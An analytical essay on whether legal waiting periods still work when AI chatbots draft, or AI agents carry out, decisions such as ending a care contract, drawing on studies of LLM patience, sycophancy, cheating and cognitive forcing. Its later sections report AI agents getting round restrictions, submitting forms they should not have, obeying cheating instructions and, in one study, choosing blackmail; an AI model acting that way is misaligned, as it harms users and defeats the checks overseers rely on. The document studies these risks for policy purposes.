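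Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave the same test to 29 other models. Only leading models, including the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3, chose sensibly at least 95 percent of the time, and some of the smaller Claude models did so with a crude rule that broke down over longer periods. A small model's failure is therefore weak evidence about the strongest ones. Tak and colleagues also found that their version of Qwen3-4B accepted longer delays for less extra money than shorter ones, so a single rate of impatience can't describe it. Qwen3-8B needed more money for longer delays, as one would expect.

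The prompt can also change how patient a model seems. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models' choices changed between prompts that stressed the future and prompts that stressed the present. DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, which reason in writing before answering, chose later rewards when the prompt stressed the future. They only partly adjusted their choices to the identity and location of the person they were deciding for. When they decided as AI systems, they favoured the future.

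Choices between hypothetical sums of money are a poor test of an AI system's preferences because the system can't spend money. Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether it preferred $20 or $30. It reasoned that it couldn't receive money and should say it was indifferent, but then it chose the $30. That choice may have reflected only a guess about what the user expected.

### Why a hyperbola does not show present bias

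Suppose k is 0.1 a month and the choice is between $1,000 now and $1,300 in six months. The later sum is worth 1,300 / 1.6, or about $813, so a chooser who follows the formula takes the $1,000. If both payments move two years further away, the $1,000 is worth about $294 and the $1,300 is worth $325, so the chooser prefers the $1,300. But once those two years have passed, the $1,000 is immediate again, and a chooser who reapplies the formula will switch to it.

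That reversal is the sign of present bias, but GPT-4o's curve doesn't show a reversal, because it records answers given at a single moment about delays of different lengths. A model could plan with the same curve and still keep to the plan when the date came. Every choice GPT-4o faced also included an immediate payment, so the choices did not test whether it would choose differently between two future dates.

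A hyperbola can have other causes. Cognitive noise, which Enke and Graeber studied in people, produces a similar curve. A language model might also have difficulty valuing distant amounts, or it might repeat patterns from the many human answers and economics textbooks in its training text. Repetition would fit the finding that more capable models follow the hyperbola more closely, since they imitate their training text better, but this is speculation.

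### Choosing in advance and choosing at the moment

A real test would have the same system choose in advance and then again when it has to act, as in experiments where people divide tedious tasks between two dates. Such tests of AI systems seem to be rare. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a partial version, in which a model chooses between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, and then between the same rewards with both moved far into the future. This is better than measuring a single discount curve, but both questions are hypothetical, and the model never chooses again when the future date arrives.

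*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted Mischel's experiments with children and treats to test models over repeated decisions. At each of 20 steps, a model could eat an imaginary marshmallow for one point and end the game, or keep waiting for two points at the end. The researchers ran the game 84,540 times with eight models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B. All eight date from 2024 or 2025, and most were small or cheap for their time. More than four in five runs lasted to the end.

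This result doesn't rule out present bias. Because the later reward is twice as large, a player with no other reason for impatience should wait whenever β, the weight on everything that isn't immediate, is above 0.5. Nearly all human estimates of β are above 0.5, so most present-biased people would also wait. A harder test would offer 1.1 points for waiting instead of 2.

The runs that ended early don't look like present bias either. The model ate early in about 18 percent of runs and at the first opportunity in about 6 percent, so in nearly two-thirds of the runs that ended early, it had already waited at least once. The larger reward gets closer at every step, so a player with a fixed β who is willing to wait at the start should be even more willing later.

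Chance is a simpler explanation, because language models usually generate text partly at random. If a model had a 0.7 percent chance of eating at each later step, about one in eight runs that got past the first step would end early. Rare lapses add up in the same way for a spouse who can file for divorce on any day.

In the last few steps, about 20 percent of the models' stated reasons for eating mentioned fatigue, boredom or accumulated effort. A model does the same kind of computation at step 20 as at step 1, so these reasons probably come from human stories about waiting. Some prompts also encouraged such stories by telling the model that it was a child or craved sweets. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) reports a related experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in which 24 percent of runs ended early.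 When both the ages and the cravings were removed from the prompts, nearly every run lasted to the end.

Neither experiment asked the model beforehand what it would do. Researchers could easily add that question, but they would have to decide whether to leave the answer in the text the model reads when it later chooses. The model may stick to an answer it can see merely to be consistent, but if the answer is deleted, the model chooses with no record of having given one. Running both versions would show how much that record affects the choice.

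The choice should also concern something the agent does. For example, an agent could plan on Monday to check every figure in a report and later skip the dull ones. Even this gap would not prove present bias, because the agent might have lost track of the plan or learned that the figures no longer mattered. Experiments on human workers have a similar weakness.

### What a pause does to a language model

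None of these experiments tested a model again after a day's wait, so we have to infer the effect of a pause from how language models work. A model computes only while it is reading or writing, so no mood fades between requests. If neither the model nor the text has changed after the pause, every possible next word has the same probability as before.

Suppose an agent reads an insulting email from a landlord and drafts a furious reply, but a rule stops it from sending anything until the next morning. A human secretary might feel calmer by then, but the agent would restart with the same email and its own furious draft in front of it, so the wait might not change its reply.

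The agent might still give a different answer in the morning, but only because it chooses words partly at random, and it could have given that answer a second later. This randomness is why asking twice can help. If a prompt leads to blackmail in 22 percent of runs and the system may act only when two fresh runs agree, the rate falls to 0.22 × 0.22, or about 5 percent. At 72 percent, the rate with "desperate" boosted, two runs would still agree on blackmail about half the time. Running the same model again mainly filters out bad actions it rarely takes, and does little about a strong, consistent tendency toward one. Waiting a day between the two runs should not lower the rate any further.

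Waiting does not remove the influence of the insulting email or the draft, but an operator could remove it at once by restarting the agent without them. People can't forget on request. But the email may also contain the rent's due date, and an agent that never sees it may miss the deadline. A short neutral summary could keep the date and drop the insults, as long as whoever writes it, perhaps another model, doesn't carry over the tone.

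New facts can also change the answer. In the version of the blackmail story with a seven-minute deadline, the restrictions would already have been in force after a ten-minute pause. If the model learned this when it restarted, it would have had less reason to make the threat. The pause would have worked because the opportunity had passed, as it can for a person waiting to collect a gun. Agents that receive new messages during a wait may change their decisions often, and an observer could easily mistake this for cooling off.

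### When more reasoning helps

People can think about a choice throughout a waiting period. A language model deliberates mainly by writing out its reasoning, so extra time matters only if the model can use it to write more. Tak and colleagues found that models that reason in writing are more consistent. For example, they are less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and then C to A. But these models responded more strongly to induced emotions, because the written reasoning could build on the fear or anger and supply arguments for it.

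Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that written reasoning made a smaller model (4 billion parameters) more impatient and a larger one (8 billion) more patient. They describe the smaller model's change as stronger present bias. But the smaller sum in their questionnaire is always available today, so the results can't distinguish present bias from a general dislike of waiting.

More reasoning may also come too late to change the decision. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) followed 1,004 decisions in which an agent chose among four actions, writing about 140 sentences of reasoning on average before each choice. Before the agent wrote anything, the action it eventually took had a 34 percent probability, compared with 25 percent if all four were equally likely. So the agent had mostly not chosen in advance, and the reasoning did affect its choice. But the preferred action typically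 stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. After that, sentences that took in facts about the situation fell from 68 to 29 percent of the text.

If other agents behave the same way, asking an agent to extend its reasoning will often produce more words in support of a choice it has already made. Starting again from the original facts would give the agent a better chance of reaching a different answer, though this inference also needs testing.

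Bogdanov and colleagues report that more reasoning goes with more self-contradiction, but their evidence is weak. Among runs that ended early, the model argued both for waiting and for eating in 0.4 percent of those where its text had the fewest words such as "because", "if" and "but", and in 1.9 percent of those where it had the most. A text that fairly weighs both sides would also contain more of these words, and the measure could count it as a contradiction.

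Manakina and colleagues have stronger evidence that extra reflection can do harm. When the rules required the model to question itself at each step, the odds that it would eat at that step were 42 percent higher than when questioning was optional. Forced questioning was still riskier after the researchers removed the cravings and ages from the prompts. Each round of questions may have given the model another chance to reconsider a decision that was already right.

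## What a waiting period still does when AI drafts or carries out the decision

A pause by itself seems to do little for a language model's choices. So when AI takes over part of a human decision, a waiting period has to work mainly through the person. Whether it can work that way depends on what the person still has to do after the wait begins.

### Three ways to end a contract

Suppose a man pays a small firm to look after his mother at home. One evening the carer arrives two hours late and is rude about it, and he wants to end the contract that night. Suppose the law makes him give notice and then confirm it at least seven days later. Once he confirms, the firm gives his mother's place to another family, and he can't get it back.

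He might use AI only to draft the notice. He tells a chatbot what happened and sends what it writes. A week later he has to log in and confirm.

He might make the decision himself but have an AI agent carry it out. He types "get rid of them", and the agent finds the form, files the notice and confirms it on the eighth day. Unless the agent checks with him again, his part ends within seconds.

Or an agent might decide under standing instructions. Last spring, after a row with a cleaning company, he told his agent to drop any household service that let the family down. The agent now finds the late arrival in the firm's visit log, judges that it counts as letting the family down, and files the notice. He may not know yet that the carer was late.

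### Cooling needs a second question

The man's anger fades at the same speed whether he or an AI fills in the form, but calming down changes the outcome only if he faces the choice again. If AI only drafts the notice, he does, because he has to confirm it himself. If an agent files the notice, waits and confirms it, the contract will end even if he has calmed down by the eighth day.

Under older waiting periods, people reconsidered their decision as a by-product of the procedure. A French patient has to come back to sign, and a Chinese couple has to return for the divorce certificate, so they can hardly avoid thinking about the choice again. When an AI agent handles the procedure, the wait is just as long, but the procedure no longer makes the person reconsider.

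An agent could also improve on the older rules by asking the user. In the Australian experiment on cancelling, people switched only when researchers asked them directly, and an agent can easily put that question to every user. It has to ask after the wait, because a man asked "Are you sure?" on the first evening will still be furious when he answers. If he is too busy to reply, treating his silence as a yes ends the contract by inertia, while treating it as a no keeps him with a firm he may want to leave.

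The man wrote his standing instruction in anger months ago, on the day of his row with the cleaners. He got over the row long ago, but the instruction is as harsh as ever. A seven-day wait in the autumn won't help unless the agent shows him the instruction and asks whether it should apply to his mother's carers. It might be better to put a delay at the start, so that the agent asks him a week after he writes a sweeping instruction whether he still means it.

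*Assistant or Actor?* (2026) examines whether dissatisfied users who are new to AI agents object to the agent's errors or to its going beyond what they had authorised. The man could have regrets even though the agent did exactly what he told it to, because he no longer wants it. More accurate and more obedient agents would not prevent that kind of regret.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

The man may spend part of the week talking to a chatbot about the carer, and chatbots tend to agree with their users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. The models endorsed what users had done 49 percent more often than people did. They also sided with the writer in 51 percent of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in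 the wrong.

The researchers had 800 Americans discuss a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some got a chatbot that agreed with them as readily as commercial models do, and others got one that agreed less readily. Those with the more agreeable chatbot rated themselves about 25 percent higher on how right they had been, or roughly one point on a seven-point scale, and were about 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise try to repair the relationship.

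In two more experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a written dilemma and read a single reply. The effects were much larger, with conviction up by 62 and 43 percent, but the live chats are a better guide to the man's case because he was there when the carer arrived and has his own memory of what happened. Whether the reply sounded warm or neutral made no significant difference, nor did whether people thought it came from a person or from AI, so a label saying "written by AI" probably wouldn't help him.

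Everyone in the live experiment talked to a chatbot, so part of the difference may come from the critical chatbot talking people down. If so, a chatbot can help someone cool off. Cheng and colleagues also measured conviction rather than anger, and they measured it right after the conversation, so it is only a guess that a chatbot can keep someone angry for a week. The guess is reasonable because people can bring back anger by going over the insult, and a sympathetic chatbot lets them do that at any hour.

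In an exploratory analysis in the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the agreeable chatbot mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often, which might explain how agreement affects users. The man might never wonder whether the carer's previous client had had a fall.

Friends and relatives could correct this, as they sometimes do during a wait. But *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that repeated conversations with agreeable AI about personal dilemmas changed how people approached those close to them. Someone used to being understood without effort may be slower to call a sister who is likely to argue.

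People who are more certain may also be less open to later advice. In a small follow-up analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people answered questions and then saw a different answer from an AI system. For each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, the odds that they adopted the AI's answer were 42 percent lower. If quarrels work the same way, a chatbot that makes the man more certain on Monday makes him harder to persuade on Thursday, even for a better chatbot.

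### What people ask of a machine

A human go-between can create an informal waiting period. A secretary told to end the care contract might suggest sleeping on it, or quietly leave the letter until morning. Experiments on cheating suggest that AI agents are less likely than people to resist in this way.

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people roll a die in private and report the result, with higher numbers earning more money. 95 percent were honest when they reported their own rolls, about 75 percent when they wrote explicit rules for a machine to report for them, and only about 15 percent when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

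The dial somewhat exaggerates the drop, because the researchers counted any setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating, and a person who moved it one notch may not have considered that lying. Still, a vague goal spares people from spelling out what they want done, and "Get rid of them" is also vague. The agent might decide that the contract will end sooner if the notice accuses the carers of endangering the man's mother, and he would never have to write that accusation himself.

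When people gave instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they did not ask for significantly more from machines than from other people. The agents differed much more. About half of the human agents refused to cheat fully even though the researchers paid them to comply, while the language models overwhelmingly obeyed. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced the cheating but usually didn't end it. Current agents may behave differently when a mother's care is at stake, because the models tested included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now about two years old, and the stakes were a few cents.

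Delegation can also improve conduct. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found more cooperation when people delegated to artificial agents in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. But in an earlier experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, people who delegated a decision about sharing money tended to pick the human agents who would give away the least. One possible reason for the difference is that everyone in the group game gains if they can commit in advance, and delegating the choice to an agent lets them do that.

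### Present bias and cancelling on time

A delay before delivery still weakens present bias as long as a person is choosing at the time of the order. If the man tells an agent to buy a television and the law delays delivery by three days, he waits as long for it as if he had ordered it himself. Ending the care contract is different because part of the reward is the satisfaction of telling the firm that the contract is over. He gets that satisfaction as soon as the agent sends the notice, however long the contract then takes to end.

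Agents could make a bigger difference to rights to cancel. The buyer with a β of 0.7 who regretted her coat never returned it, because the effort of 20 outweighed a refund of 25 that was worth only 17.5 to her on the day. Suppose an agent does everything except give her approval, which takes her an effort of 2. Returning the coat today is then worth 17.5 − 2 = 15.5 to her. Returning it tomorrow still looks slightly better, at 0.7 × (25 − 2) = 16.1, so she may keep putting it off. But on the last day she will approve the return. The main remaining risk is that she forgets, and the agent can remind her.

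Someone still has to post physical goods back, so cancellation by AI agents should help buyers most with subscriptions, insurance and other contracts where there is nothing to return. If agents cancelled reliably, the right to cancel would also cost sellers more than it does now, and pushy selling would become less profitable.

The same ease can do harm when the person is angry. A man who dreads telephoning the firm's manager may put off the call for several days and calm down in the meantime, so he gets a cooling-off period that no law required. If an AI agent contacts the firm for him, he loses that delay.

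Standing instructions can protect people from present bias because people give them in advance. Someone who can have 100 on a certain date or 130 a week later will prefer the 130 if she instructs her agent a month ahead. When the date arrives, she will want the 100, and she will probably overrule the agent if one message is enough to do it. A short delay before changes take effect, such as a day, would solve this, because she would have to ask for the 100 while it was still in the future and the 130 still looked better. The delay would have to apply only to changes that bring a reward closer, or it would also stop her from immediately halting an agent that was making a mistake.

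### Faster facts, and less patience with not knowing

An agent can collect most existing information in minutes, including the firm's inspection reports, the terms of the contract and which rival firms have a free place. A seven-day wait still lets the man find out what happens next, such as whether the firm apologises, sends a different carer or is late again on Friday. It also gives him time to think about what his mother would lose.

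An agent with standing instructions can respond to some new information by itself. Suppose a man tells his agent to end his mother's care contract unless the firm sends a different carer within the week. If the firm does so during the waiting period, the contract continues without his doing anything more. But the agent will act only on the facts he thought to mention. If his mother has grown fond of the current carer, the agent won't take that into account, and he won't find out unless he visits.

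To use a wait well, people have to leave a question open for a while, and AI advice seems to discourage this. In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice alone nearly eliminated people's willingness to decline to answer a question, even though the advice was usually wrong. Paying people for accuracy made them seek and follow the advice less often. It also made them somewhat more willing to withhold an answer, but they still did so far less than people without AI.

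The finding concerns declining to answer a question, which differs from postponing a decision about a parent's care, but it suggests that AI drafting could discourage people from waiting. A finished, well-written notice looks like an answer, so a man who would otherwise have waited to see how he felt on Sunday may find it easier to press send.

### Pausing, or answering first

Researchers have tried to make people think harder about AI advice by slowing them down or by making them commit to an answer before they see the advice. They call these methods cognitive forcing. The delays last seconds or minutes, so they are a much weaker test than a legal waiting period would be, but they show when a pause has to come to be useful.

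In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people answered science questions with help from an AI system and reported how much they trusted it. When trust was above 8 out of 10, one group had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's recommendation before giving a final answer. They relied on the AI more appropriately and answered more accurately. Another group waited ten seconds before the recommendation appeared, watching a message that the AI was thinking. This pause was meant to make distrustful people use the advice more, but it didn't. Because the two pauses were used on people with opposite problems, timing alone may not explain the different results. The results do agree with experiments by Imas and colleagues, in which an hour's wait changed choices only when people already knew their options.

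Extra time alone may not make people's decisions more accurate, though a pause might keep AI from tilting them. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared AI systems that recommend an answer with one that helps people weigh hypotheses. People took 48.5 seconds per decision when weighing hypotheses and 28.9 seconds with a plain recommendation, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly. The recommendation made people more inclined to say yes than the control group, while the slower design had no significant effect on that inclination.

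The best recent test of answering before seeing AI advice is Yan's *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (2026), which randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers in China to three groups. Two groups worked through 12 classroom scenarios with AI advice, half of it right and half misleading. One of these groups recorded its own judgment, saw the advice and then gave a final answer. The other saw the advice first, answered, reviewed the scenario and answered again.

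When the advice was misleading, the odds of a correct final answer were 1.9 times as high among those who had judged first. If 30 percent of the advice-first group had answered correctly, about 45 percent of the judge-first group would have. Both groups gave two answers, so a second look alone can't explain the difference. A review seems to help less when the reviewer has already seen someone else's answer.

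Judging first may lower accuracy when the advice is right. The odds of a correct answer were 18 percent lower in that case, though the difference could easily be chance. If it is real, it would turn a success rate of 70 percent into about 66 percent. With these made-up starting rates, judging first gains 15 points when the advice is bad and loses about 4 when it is good, so it improves overall accuracy only if more than about 22 percent of the advice is bad. Strong models probably err less often than that on simple factual questions, but a chatbot that has heard only one side of a quarrel may err more often.

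An experiment on matching faces is some evidence that judging first doesn't make people stubborn. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people who decided before seeing correct AI advice had usually reached the AI's answer already. When the researchers counted those cases, this group agreed with the AI more often than people who saw its advice at once. The group agreed less often only when those cases were left out.

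Other recent results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that cognitive forcing reduces blind acceptance of AI advice more reliably than explanations do when people make single decisions. But three versions of it failed in an experiment where 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent, especially among participants who don't enjoy thinking hard. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several versions on people writing with AI, and most differences in overreliance were not statistically significant.

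Keeping a person's judgment separate from the AI's is also less useful when the AI is much more accurate than the person. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyses a procedure in which a person and an AI system answer independently and a second person settles any disagreement. If all three are right 70 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, the procedure is right about 78 percent of the time. If the AI is instead right 95 percent of the time, the procedure is right about 89 percent of the time, so following the AI alone would be better.

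This arithmetic applies to questions with a correct answer, such as whether the firm has broken the contract, but not to what the man wants, because the agent gets that information mainly from him. He could use the judge-first method on the eighth day by writing down what he now wants, and why, before the agent shows him the notice it drafted on the first evening.

### Cheap forms and costly trips

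AI agents remove much of the effort of filling in forms, finding offices and remembering dates. Some of this effort never served a good purpose, and people who struggle with paperwork may benefit most when it's gone. But if a lawmaker relied on the paperwork to discourage people who weren't serious, it will now mainly discourage people without an agent.

AI also makes repeat applications easy, which could defeat a waiting period altogether. Suppose a notice under the seven-day rule can be confirmed at any time in the 30 days after the wait ends. An agent that files a new notice every 30 days will always have one ready to confirm from the eighth day onwards, because each notice becomes ready just as the previous one expires. On the evening when the carer is rude, the man could end the contract immediately, because the seven days have already passed.

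Few people would set this up themselves, but a company selling agents might offer it as a way to keep options open. China's divorce rule has a similar 30-day window, but its requirement that both spouses return in person would guard against this. Trips and personal appearances are still as burdensome as before, which makes them more appealing to lawmakers who want people to show that they are serious. But the two-trip abortion laws show that requiring a trip screens out people who are poor or live far away, as well as those who have doubts.

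Agents don't always stop where a rule or an instruction requires it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models submitting sensitive forms on real websites when they should not have, or getting round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in one test Claude submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before that step. Anthropic classed most of the reported behaviour as "persistence", in which a model that could not complete its task worked around the restriction instead of stopping.

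Anthropic's agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department form, and officials processed none of them, according to New York Times reporting recounted in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026). Someone filling in the forms by hand would probably have given up long before the twentieth.

These cases don't show how often agents behave this way. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic gave neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred. The company said the real-world impact was minimal. But a persistent agent might work around a waiting period. Many waiting periods have exceptions, such as South Korea's waiver for domestic violence, and an agent told to end a contract tonight might tick the box for an emergency. The clinic, court or seller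 on the other side should therefore enforce the wait rather than rely on the user's agent to observe it.

### What consumer law requires of agents

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, says in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) that a business is responsible for what its AI agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company built the agent. The agent must respect customers' cancellation rights and must not make them difficult to use. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover.

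If the care firm's chatbot wrongly told the man he had no right to cancel, the firm could not blame the software. But the guidance deals mainly with agents that businesses use on their customers. It leaves open several questions about an agent that acts for the buyer, such as whether the agent's click counts as the confirmation a waiting-period rule requires.

The CMA comes closest to this in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), which describes a hypothetical service that manages a customer's shopping and household bills. Its agent switches providers and cancels subscriptions within limits the customer has approved, and alerts the customer before any decision that is irreversible or has a large impact. The suggested safeguards include mandatory confirmation for high-risk actions and clear liability if the agent exceeds its instructions.

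If the man doesn't reply, the contract ends when the agent only has to alert him, but continues when the agent needs his confirmation. The CMA's example sets no timing for the alert or the confirmation, so an agent could ask for confirmation ten seconds after the angry message and meet the suggested safeguard without giving him time to cool off.

The confirmation rule that Australia's consumer regulator wants for doorstep and telephone sales could have the same gap. If the buyer's AI agent could confirm automatically, the rule would protect her from the salesperson but not from her own first reaction. Legislators could close the gap by requiring the buyer to confirm personally, after the wait, in reply to a neutral question.

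In the table below, cells marked "evidence" rest on experiments with people or on records of what agents did, and cells marked "inference" follow from how the mechanism works. None of the experiments on AI advice tested a waiting period of a day or more.

| Mechanism | A person decides and AI drafts | A person decides and an agent carries it out | An agent decides under standing instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
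| Cooling | Still works, because the person has to confirm (inference); agreeable chatbots strengthen conviction (evidence) | Works only if the agent asks again after the wait (inference) | Fails unless the person reviews the instruction; old anger can survive in it (inference) |
| Present bias | A delay before delivery works as before (evidence from choices without AI) | The delay still works, and cancelling on time gets easier (inference) | Choosing in advance already weakens the bias (evidence from choices without AI), unless the person can overrule the agent at once (inference) |
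| Thinking | Judging before seeing the advice protects against bad advice (evidence, over minutes) | Little effect unless the agent returns the choice to the person (inference) | The person has to do the thinking when writing the instruction (inference) |
| Learning | The wait matters mainly for arriving information (inference) | New facts help only if the agent passes them on or may act on them (inference) | The agent can respond to new facts that the instruction covers (inference) |
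| Effort cost | Writing gets cheaper, but the person still sends and confirms (inference) | Agents submit forms and can get round fees (evidence); trips still screen people out (inference) | Repeated filing can keep an application permanently ready (inference) |
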